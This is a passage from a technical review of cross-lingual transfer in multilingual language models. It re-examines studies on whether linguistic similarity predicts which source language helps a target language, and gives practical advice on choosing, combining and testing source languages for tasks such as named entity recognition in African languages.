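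Several of their results suggest that the predictions rely largely on recognizing individual languages. The five facts about script, family, region and so on can also be used to tell languages apart, and they predict nearly as well as 387 features. With the stricter tuning that lowered the typological result to 0.58, the five facts gave 0.57. A single typological feature, chosen without using the held-out language, still gave 0.467. The 25 most important features changed almost completely depending on which language was held out. Harmsen and colleagues take this as a sign that hundreds of features carry one coarse signal about transfer, but we would also expect this if many different features could distinguish the languages equally well.

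They also gave each language another language's WALS features, while leaving the Grambank features in place. The correlation rose from 0.705 to an average of 0.751, and all ten random reassignments gave a higher correlation than the real data. The real WALS features therefore added nothing useful to the Grambank features, which reached 0.780 alone. To test whether the Grambank features predict transfer through similarity, the researchers would have to reassign those too. If the forest still predicted well, it would be using them as labels for the languages.

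Harmsen and colleagues come close to this interpretation in an appendix. When they included languages with less complete data, the forest's score rose from 0.705 to 0.824, while a linear model based on similarity, script and distances stayed at chance. They attribute the changes in the forest's score to how easily it can separate the feature profiles rather than to a stronger typological signal.

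The correlation of 0.41 for pairs in which both languages are unseen is better evidence, because the forest can't have learned either language's usual scores. But even this correlation may not reflect similarity. A feature such as having definite articles could identify European languages, which tend to have plentiful, clean text and may be good sources for that reason.

Similarity shows some relation to transfer when the direction of transfer is ignored. Harmsen and colleagues averaged each language pair's scores in the two directions and ran Mantel tests. The averaged scores, treated as distances, correlated with typological distance at 0.27 (p = 0.015) and with difference in script at 0.33. When they entered both together with genealogical and geographic distance, only script remained significant. Similarity of grammar may therefore have a modest effect on which languages help each other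 in pretraining, but this effect is hard to separate from that of script.

### Fine-tuning a model that already follows instructions

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, studied something closer to ordinary zero-shot transfer. They fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on one benchmark in one language at a time, then tested them on the same benchmark in ten other languages. The four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, truthfulness and general knowledge. Every language had the same training and test questions in translation.

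Unlike mBERT, these models could attempt the task before fine-tuning. Transfer is therefore the change in score after fine-tuning, and there was little room for gains. The average gain in another language was 1.25 points and the median was 0.5. The average gain was 3.91 points on TruthfulQA, the truthfulness benchmark, and 0.69, 0.41 and −0.03 on the other three. TruthfulQA accounts for almost four fifths of the overall average gain, so a correlation with that average largely reflects one benchmark.

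Across the 110 language pairs, the gains had these Spearman correlations with URIEL distances:

| Distance | Correlation with gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | −0.605 | < 0.001 |
| Phonological | −0.206 | 0.031 |
| Sound inventory | −0.157 | 0.102 |

Languages with more similar syntax helped each other more, while similarity in their sounds mattered little, which resembles Blaschke and colleagues' result for parsing. The p-values treat the language pairs as independent although they come from only 11 languages, so the phonological result is weak evidence. The distances also use feature values that URIEL filled in, which partly reflect ancestry, and four of the languages are Romance.

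These correlations pool all the targets, which differ a lot in how much they gain. Dymkiewicz and colleagues estimate that the target accounts for 75% of the variance in gains and the source for 9%. The 75% seems to include differences between benchmarks, but the target language alone still accounts for about 65% of the variance in their published language-by-language matrix. Spanish gained at least 1.44 points from every source, while Bengali never gained more than 0.91.

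The same matrix shows how much this can matter if we use shared branch as a simple measure of similarity, a comparison the paper doesn't make. Pairs from the same branch, such as Spanish and Italian or Hindi and Bengali, gained 0.50 points more on average than other pairs. When we compare sources separately for each of the eight targets that have a relative in the study, the average advantage of a relative is 0.32 points. So about a third of the apparent benefit arises because Spanish and Italian, which each have three relatives among the sources, gain a lot from almost any source. The rest seems to be an effect of the source.

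The effect is small in practice. Seven of the targets other than English have a related language in the study. For these, a randomly chosen source scores 0.46 points below the best one on average, a related language scores 0.22 below, and English scores 0.18 below. Choosing a related language therefore beats choosing at random, but English, the usual default, does just as well. For instance, Hindi raised the Bengali score by 0.67 points, and English raised it by 0.91.

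For a given source, Dymkiewicz and colleagues also found almost no agreement between the nine models' rankings of the targets by gain. The median Kendall's rank correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no agreement. Averages over models can therefore show a clear pattern that doesn't hold for any single model.

### Worked examples in another language

In their 2026 study of prompting, Philippy and colleagues put four worked examples in one language before a question in another. They tested six models with 1 to about 4 billion parameters on seven tasks: inference, topic classification, recognising paraphrases, mathematics, general knowledge and two tests of common-sense reasoning. Each task covered 7 to 18 languages. Because the examples and questions were translations of each other, differences in content can't explain differences between source languages.

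Philippy and colleagues calculated correlations between the scores and four kinds of lang2vec similarity (syntactic, genealogical, phonological and featural), separately for each task and model. Only a few combinations showed even a moderate correlation, and not consistently. Similarity inside the model, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA) in the last layer, correlated much more strongly with the scores. They conclude that prompted models rely on the structure they learned in pretraining rather than on linguistic similarity. They suggest that linguistic similarity helps to guide changes to a model's parameters, and so matters less in prompting, which doesn't change them.

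This is plausible, but their analysis can't establish it, because they didn't adjust the scores for differences between targets. English scored far above the other targets whatever the language of the examples, and Swahili, Telugu and Bengali scored far below. Suppose the target accounts for a share *p* of the variance in scores, and similarity to the source has nothing to do with how easy a target is. A within-target correlation of *r* then shows up in the pooled data as at most

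r · √(1 − p)

If *p* were 75%, a correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.25. If *p* were 95%, which is possible if four examples make little difference to the score, it would shrink to 0.11. That would fall just short of significance with the 306 transfer pairs among 18 languages, and far short with the 42 pairs among 7. The results are therefore as consistent with a real effect of similarity as with no effect.

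Target effects could also explain why internal alignment did better. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that CKA partly reflects how well a model handles each language. If scores depended only on the target, a measure that simply averaged how well the model handles the two languages would still have a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.7 with them, although it would not help in choosing a source. The correlations for CKA may be partly due to this effect. To find out, researchers would have to subtract each target's average from both the scores and the alignments, then compare the two measures again.

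The same problem affects the evidence that the results are stable. Philippy and colleagues repeated the tests on three models with different examples, and the scores for language pairs correlated at 0.9 or more between runs. But a target language that is hard in one run is also hard in the next, so the correlation could be this high even if the ranking of source languages changed completely.

They found that examples in the target language itself gave the best score only 24% of the time, but that is nearly three times as often as chance would predict. The seven tasks have 81 targets in total for each model, and one source language matches each target. If all sources were equally good, the target's own language would come first in about 7 of the 81 cases, or 9%. Having the examples in the right language therefore does seem to help. English was the worst source in 16% of experiments, about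 twice as often as chance would predict.

When a model writes free text, it may also answer in the wrong language. Neither linguistic similarity nor internal alignment correlated strongly with how often this happened (the correlations were below 0.3 in every model).

### Why good targets can look like bad sources

Philippy and colleagues also report that the languages that do best as targets are the weakest sources. They gave each language a recipient score, which is its average performance as a target across all other sources, and a donor score, which is the average performance of the other languages when it is the source. The correlation between the two scores was −0.93. English, Spanish, German and Italian were strong recipients and weak donors, while Thai, Telugu and Bengali were the reverse. Philippy and colleagues suggest that examples in a less familiar language might focus the model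 on the task instead of on patterns it has learned for English.

The way they calculated the scores provides a simpler explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss. The calculations that follow are a new analysis and not part of the study. A donor score leaves out the language itself, so each language is judged on a different set of targets. English is never tested on English, the easiest target, but every other language is. Suppose the source made no difference at all, and three targets always scored 80, 60 and 40:

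| Language | Score as a target | Targets that count towards its donor score | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | B (60) and C (40) | 50 |
| B | 60 | A (80) and C (40) | 60 |
| C | 40 | A (80) and B (60) | 70 |

Language C looks like the best source and A like the worst, although all three are equally good. The correlation between donor and recipient scores is exactly −1. This holds for any number of languages. If T(L) is the score of language L as a target and *n* is the number of languages,

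donor score of L = [sum of all target scores − T(L)] / (n − 1)

so a language's donor score always falls as its own target score rises.

Real differences between sources weaken this artificial correlation only if they are large enough. The table shows the correlation we would expect if sources differed and being a good source had nothing to do with being an easy target. The first column gives the standard deviation of the source effects as a percentage of the standard deviation of the target effects.

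| Spread of source effects | 7 languages | 18 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2% | −0.99 | −0.95 |
| 5% | −0.96 | −0.76 |
| 10% | −0.87 | −0.51 |
| 20% | −0.67 | −0.29 |

A correlation of −0.93 would arise with a spread of about 7% for 7 languages or 2% for 18. The artefact could therefore produce the whole reported correlation if the choice of source language matters very little compared with the choice of target. If the source matters more, some of the correlation must be real. The published figure alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

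The same artefact may explain the advantage of low-resource sources. With scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1 within each task and model, examples in low-resource languages scored 0.12 higher than examples in high-resource ones, and non-Latin scripts scored 0.11 higher than Latin script. By the formula, if the source made no difference, a gap between targets would produce an opposite gap between sources 1/(n − 1) times as large. Over the seven tasks, 1/(n − 1) averages 0.11, or 0.08 if tasks with more language pairs count for more. To create the whole advantage, high-resource languages would have to score 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations higher as targets. That gap is large but possible, since English is far ahead and Telugu and Bengali are far behind. The paper doesn't say whether this comparison included examples in the target's own language. If it did, every source was judged on the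 same targets, and the artefact can't explain the advantage.

Subtracting each target's average score before calculating the donor scores solves the problem. In the three-language example, every donor score then becomes 0, which correctly shows that the source makes no difference.

The correction matters in real data too, as the fine-tuning study shows. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also leave each language out of its own scores, but they measure gains instead of raw scores, which removes most of the difference between easy and hard targets. Their published donor and recipient scores have a correlation of 0.25. Estimating separate source and target effects from their matrix, which compares all sources on equal terms, raises the correlation to 0.46. Better donors also tended to be better recipients. The study used different tasks and a different method, so it doesn't disprove the opposite pattern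 in prompting, but it doesn't support the idea that good targets are generally bad sources.

### Shared machinery for grammar

Transfer scores can't show whether a model handles similar languages in similar ways internally. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, August 2026) tested this by changing a model's internal representations while it processed a sentence. The study covers 15 languages and four generative models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

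One test concerns agreement between subject and verb. After "The man near the cabinet", a model should predict *is*, and after "The men near the cabinet" it should predict *are*. The researchers looked for a single direction in the model's representations that controls this choice. If **b** is the representation of a word in the first sentence, **s** is the representation of the matching word in the second, and **a** is the direction (with length 1), they replace **b** with

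**b** + (**a**·**s** − **a**·**b**) **a**

This replaces the value of **b** along **a** with that of **s** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. In a toy model with two numbers per word, if **b** is (1, 3), **s** is (5, 4) and **a** is (1, 0), the new representation is (5, 3). The researchers trained **a** until the swap made the model predict *are* in the singular sentence.

They then applied the direction found in English to sentences in other languages. If this direction also turns Italian *è* ("is") into *sono* ("are"), the model must use at least some of the same machinery for both languages. They repeated this for pronouns that agree with a person's gender (*he* or *she*) and for questions like "I know what she saw", in which the object has moved to the front.

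Directions learned in one language worked in others for all three constructions and in all four models, significantly better than in control tests with unrelated words as answers. They also worked better between languages with similar syntax. Boguraev and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models at nine positions in the sentences, adjusting separately for the model, the source language and the target language. Syntactic distance, as measured by lang2vec, had a significant negative effect at all nine positions. Because of the adjustments, differences in difficulty between target languages can't readily explain this effect, though they could explain the correlations in the prompting study. Rahbar's similar experiment on subject–verb agreement had found no reliable trend with distance, but it used only one model.

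The researchers expected smaller models to share more between languages, since they have less capacity to handle each language separately, but size had no significant effect. At three of the nine positions, distance mattered slightly more in the larger models. This runs against the idea that similarity becomes irrelevant as models grow, but the models tested had only 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, so little can be inferred about much larger ones.

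In mGPT, the only one of the four models with public training data, languages whose directions worked well in other languages also tended to respond well to other languages' directions. The correlations were 0.70 for agreement with the subject, 0.89 for pronouns and 0.44 for questions. These "hubs" tended to have syntax close to that of the other languages in the study (correlations of 0.59 to 0.85). The link with the amount of pretraining text was weaker in every case (0.20 to 0.72). These figures are rough because there were only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

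It is also unclear which kind of similarity is responsible. Syntactic distance, Grambank features, shared tokens and the share of related words correlated with each other across the languages, and the researchers had too little data to separate their effects. Directions worked between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't be the only cause.

The seven prompting tasks don't require a model to learn grammar from the examples, so similarity may not predict transfer in them even if similar languages share more machinery for grammar. The four examples in a prompt mainly show an instruction-tuned model what kind of answer to give, and don't improve its reading of Faroese or Telugu. For a Faroese question, a Thai example may do this just as well as a Danish one. In tagging and parsing, by contrast, a model fine-tuned on Danish learns where verbs and objects go in a Danish sentence.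 The prompting study included neither task, so it leaves open whether similarity matters when the examples have to teach grammatical structure.

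## Choosing a source language

A developer with a target language, a task and no labelled data can choose a source in six steps.

1. Check whether the model's pretraining data include the target or a close relative. If not, look for a better model before comparing sources. In *RunyaNER*, AfroXLM-R (XLM-R with further pretraining on 17 African languages) averaged 46.5 F1 on Runyankore over 20 sources, against 32.8 for ordinary XLM-R. Neither model had seen Runyankore, but AfroXLM-R had seen related languages.
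2. List the languages that have training data for the task, and check that their labels mean the same thing as the labels needed in the target.
3. Pick the measure that fits the task and the model's input: syntactic similarity for parsing, syntax or ancestry for tagging, and trigram overlap for a classifier that counts strings. For names, start with ancestry, then look at distance on the map and shared words. For prompted models, the evidence is too weak to favour any linguistic measure.
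4. Check that the databases document the target well enough to meet the threshold that Blaschke and colleagues used, half of the features. If not, use the family tree or word lists.
5. Shortlist the three most similar sources, since trying three roughly halves the average loss.
6. Train a model on each, test all three on a small labelled sample, and keep the best. If nobody can label a sample, train one model on all three sources together.

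The sample can be small because it only has to identify bad sources. If it contains 150 names and a model finds 80% of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150), or about 3.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a source that scores 80% from one that scores 60%. It is too imprecise to distinguish 80% from 81%, but choosing the slightly worse source would make little difference.

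### Finding names in Luganda

In *MasakhaNER 2.0*, Adelani, Neubig and colleagues (2022) published a dataset of news text in 20 African languages in which native speakers marked the names. They added datasets for 22 other languages, fine-tuned a separate copy of the multilingual model mDeBERTaV3 on each of the 42 languages, and tested every copy on every language.

The target in this example is Luganda, a Bantu language of Uganda. None of the models in the study was pretrained on Luganda, so switching from mDeBERTaV3 to AfroXLM-R would help only through related languages such as Kinyarwanda. The table shows five of the source languages: the two best, the two that LangRank recommended, and English. Each distance is from Kampala to a city where people speak the source language.

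| Source | Relation to Luganda | Distance | F1 on Luganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | Same branch of Bantu (Great Lakes) | 380 km (Kigali) | 81.1 |
| Chichewa | Another branch of Bantu | 1,600 km (Lilongwe) | 80.0 |
| English | None | 6,500 km (London) | 76.5 |
| Luo | None | 250 km (Kisumu) | 75.9 |
| isiZulu | Another branch of Bantu | 3,400 km (Durban) | 62.0 |

Kinyarwanda is the only other Great Lakes language among the 42, so the family tree puts it first. Distance on the map puts Luo first. The selection losses are:

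- Family tree: 81.1 − 81.1 = 0
- Distance on the map: 81.1 − 75.9 = 5.2
- English: 81.1 − 76.5 = 4.6

Luo, the nearest language on the map, would have been a slightly worse source than English. LangRank also ranked Luo first, and distance was the most important feature in that ranking. But Luo's and Kinyarwanda's distances from the target language differ by only 0.007 on URIEL's scale, and a database that placed either language at a different point could reverse their order. A shortlist of three would include both, and Kinyarwanda would probably do best in a test on labelled sentences.

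Language family doesn't always predict the best source language. For Kinyarwanda, the best source was Hausa, which belongs to a different family. Luganda, which is in the same family as Kinyarwanda, was not among the top two.

*RunyaNER* provides a second check on Runyankore, a close relative of Luganda, with scores for all 20 source languages averaged over three models. A measure based on location, region and script selects Kinyarwanda, the best source, which scores 58.4. URIEL's typological features select Luganda, which scores 3.8 points below Kinyarwanda. A random choice would score 20 points below it on average. One measure based on the models' representations selects Twi, a language of Ghana, which scores 15 points below Kinyarwanda. This measure also needs labelled names in Runyankore, so a developer without labels couldn't use it.

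### English as the default

*Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Language Selection Using Linguistic Similarity* (Eronen, Ptaszynski and Masui, 2023) cites a survey, which found that 149 of 157 papers on cross-lingual learning used English.

In Adelani and colleagues' study, the best source for each African language averaged 71.3 and English averaged 56.9, a gain of 14 points. A developer can expect a smaller gain, because nobody knows which source is best before testing them all. LangRank's first choice averaged 64.2, 7 points above English, and scored lower than English on five of the 20 targets.

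Nearly half of the 14 points also comes from three targets, isiXhosa, isiZulu and chiShona. Names in these languages often start with a lower-case prefix and have a capital in the middle, as the language names do. Models trained on English learn to rely on a capital at the start of the word, and score only 24.5 on isiXhosa, compared with 83.7 for a model trained on isiZulu. Without these three targets, the best source beats English by 9 points on average, and LangRank's first choice beats it by 3.

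English was a strong source for non-African languages. On the 20 such targets other than English itself, it averaged about 72, compared with about 71 for LangRank's first choice and about 76 for the best source. Most of these targets are Indo-European.

Eronen and colleagues tested eight languages on three tasks in 2023, and their 2026 study reports the same correlations for these tasks. They conclude that developers should choose a source by similarity instead of defaulting to English, partly because the best source scored significantly higher than English. But the best source can never score lower than English, even if similarity does not predict transfer. A fairer test compares English with the source that a similarity measure would have picked. The table uses the published scores to make this comparison for XLM-R and qWALS, Eronen and colleagues' distance based on WALS. It gives the average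 selection loss in points over the seven targets other than English.

| Task | Always English | Closest source by qWALS |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Named entity recognition | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Sentiment analysis | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Structural similarity is clearly the better guide for parsing. For sentiment it makes no difference, and for names English is the safer choice. Using Russian as the source for Croatian loses 26.6 points, which accounts for most of the 6.0-point gap for names, but English still does better when that pair is excluded. Seven target languages are too few to be sure about names, particularly as English did so badly on some African languages.

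A third study seems to make a stronger case against English, but it didn't test models on a labelled task. In *Subword Evenness (SuE) as a Predictor of Cross-lingual Transfer to Low-resource Languages*, Pelloni, Shaitarova and Samardzic (2022) continued the pretraining of mBERT, XLM-R and mT5 on raw text in one of 19 well-resourced languages. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on 30 low-resource languages, none of them Indo-European. English was never among the five best sources on average, but it wasn't far behind. With XLM-R, Korean lowered the average perplexity from 98.1 to 40.2, and English lowered it to 44.9. This doesn't show that Korean would be a better source for a tagger. The paper also states that English is rarely the best choice, but that statement comes from its review of earlier studies and applies only to targets outside Europe.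 The same review found English to be the best source for European targets.

Pelloni and colleagues also propose choosing sources by how evenly a tokenizer splits their words. Sources with uneven splits tended to give lower perplexity, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.56 depending on the model. For all eight targets that had a relative among the sources, at least one of the five languages with the most uneven splits did better than the relative. But picking the best of five after seeing the results gives those languages a large advantage over a single relative. The measure also doesn't depend on the target, so it ranks the sources in the same order for every target.

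English belongs on most shortlists as a fourth candidate, because testing one more model takes little extra work and the newer evidence on generative models doesn't rule it out. English did as well as a related language in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' 2025 fine-tuning study, and Philippy and colleagues' 2026 prompting results are too uncertain to count against it.

### Training on several sources at once

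Combining source languages protects against a bad first choice. When Adelani and colleagues trained on LangRank's top two languages together, the average F1 was 69.8, compared with 64.2 for its first choice alone. Training a separate model on each of the two and keeping the better one would have given 69.7. At least for recognizing names, a developer who can't test the two candidates does as well on average by combining them as by picking the better one.

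For Luganda, LangRank recommended Luo and isiZulu. Models trained on each language alone scored 75.9 and 62.0, respectively. A model trained on both scored 78.1, which was also higher than the score from English. Part of such gains may come from the larger training set, because the researchers pooled all the data from both languages.

Combining matters less when the sources are already good. The two best sources together averaged 73.1, only 1.8 points more than the best one alone. In *RunyaNER*, every set of four sources beat the top choice of the measure that had selected it:

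| Measure | Top choice alone | Top four together |
|---|---|---|
| Location, region and script | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| URIEL typology | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Similarity of average name representations | 58.4 | 64.1 |
| Similarity of the whole spread of name representations | 43.4 | 55.8 |

Kinyarwanda alone (58.4) did slightly better than two of the four sets. Adding sources partly makes up for a poor ranking, but a good ranking still helps.

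### Signs that the choice has gone wrong

If several unrelated languages tie for closest to the target, or every source is at the maximum distance, missing data may be the cause, so the developer should check how many features the comparison used.

Some source languages transfer poorly to almost every target, and a low score in the source's own language can be an early sign of this. Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon, had the lowest average of the 42 sources in Adelani and colleagues' study (41.0, compared with 64 for chiShona) and scored only 5.8 on Runyankore. But it was the second-best source for Fon, a language of Benin, where it scored 11 points higher than English, so a poor average is not enough reason to exclude a source without testing it.

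Spelling conventions can matter more than ancestry. LangRank recommended Swahili as the source for chiShona, and both are Bantu languages, but transfer from Swahili scored only 32.4. Transfer from isiZulu, which puts capitals inside names as chiShona does, scored 77.5. Family trees and grammar databases don't record this convention, but it is easy to see in a page of text from each language.

The labels may also differ. The African datasets mark dates as well as names, but many of the others don't mark dates, so Adelani and colleagues compared only people, places and organisations. Otherwise a model trained to mark dates would have scored lower on targets without date labels, however similar the languages were.

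The effect of differences in the kind of text is harder to judge. Models trained on Kinyarwanda score 81.1 on Luganda but only 58.4 on Runyankore, although all three are Great Lakes languages. In the Luganda news text, about one word in six belongs to a name or date. The Runyankore text includes conversation and has one name or date for every 43 words, so a model trained on news may predict too many. The two studies also used different models and labels, which could explain some of the gap. In the sentiment data of Eronen and colleagues, a mismatch did no visible harm. The Croatian training set is about 2,000 news articles, while most of the others are product reviews, yet Croatian was the best source for XLM-R on English, Polish, Russian and Japanese.

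A developer can compare two of the shortlisted models without labels by running them on the same target text and counting how often they disagree. If two taggers give different tags to 40% of the words, at least one is wrong on each of those words, so at least one of the taggers must be wrong on at least 20% of the text. Agreement is less informative, because two models can make the same mistake.

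### When to label, translate or skip the source

A generative model may already do the task well in the target language from instructions alone. Testing one on the labelled sample first takes little work, and if it scores high, training on data in a source language would add little.

Labelling more data in the target language is often the next best use of time. Adelani and colleagues estimate that marking names takes about half an hour for 100 sentences and two and a half hours for 500. Training on 100 sentences gave an average F1 below 50, which is worse than transferring from English, but training on 500 gave more than 75, which is better than transferring from the best source language chosen in hindsight. Fine-tuning the transferred model on the same sentences raised its scores further.

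Part-of-speech tagging needs fewer labelled sentences than named entity recognition, because every word in a sentence gives the model a tag to learn from, while many words aren't part of a name. For Faroese, training a tagger on about 40 sentences was enough to beat transfer.

The time estimates don't include training the annotators or settling disagreements. For Nigerian Pidgin, chance-corrected agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) was 0.648 at first and reached 0.966 only after the coordinator discussed the differences with them. A developer who can't find speakers willing to do this work still has to choose a source language.

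The choice of source language hardly matters when there is plenty of labelled data in the target language. In *RunyaNER*, models trained on 15,001 Runyankore sentences plus data from one other language had average scores between 80.7 and 81.9, depending on which of 20 languages was added. Without the Runyankore sentences, the averages ranged from 5.8 to 58.4. The paper calls 15,001 sentences a modest amount of target data, but that is 30 times the 500 someone can label in an afternoon, so the results don't show how much the source matters with a few hundred.

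Another option is to machine-translate an existing training set into the target language. This is most promising for tasks with one label per sentence, such as topic classification, because the label still applies after translation. It requires a good translation system for the target language, which many low-resource languages lack. For named entity recognition, software also has to match each label to the translated words, and its mistakes end up in the training data. Eronen and colleagues cite work by Weber and Steedman in which ordinary transfer with XLM-R did better than carrying name labels across translated text. Parsing is harder still because translation can change a sentence's structure and make the original labels wrong.
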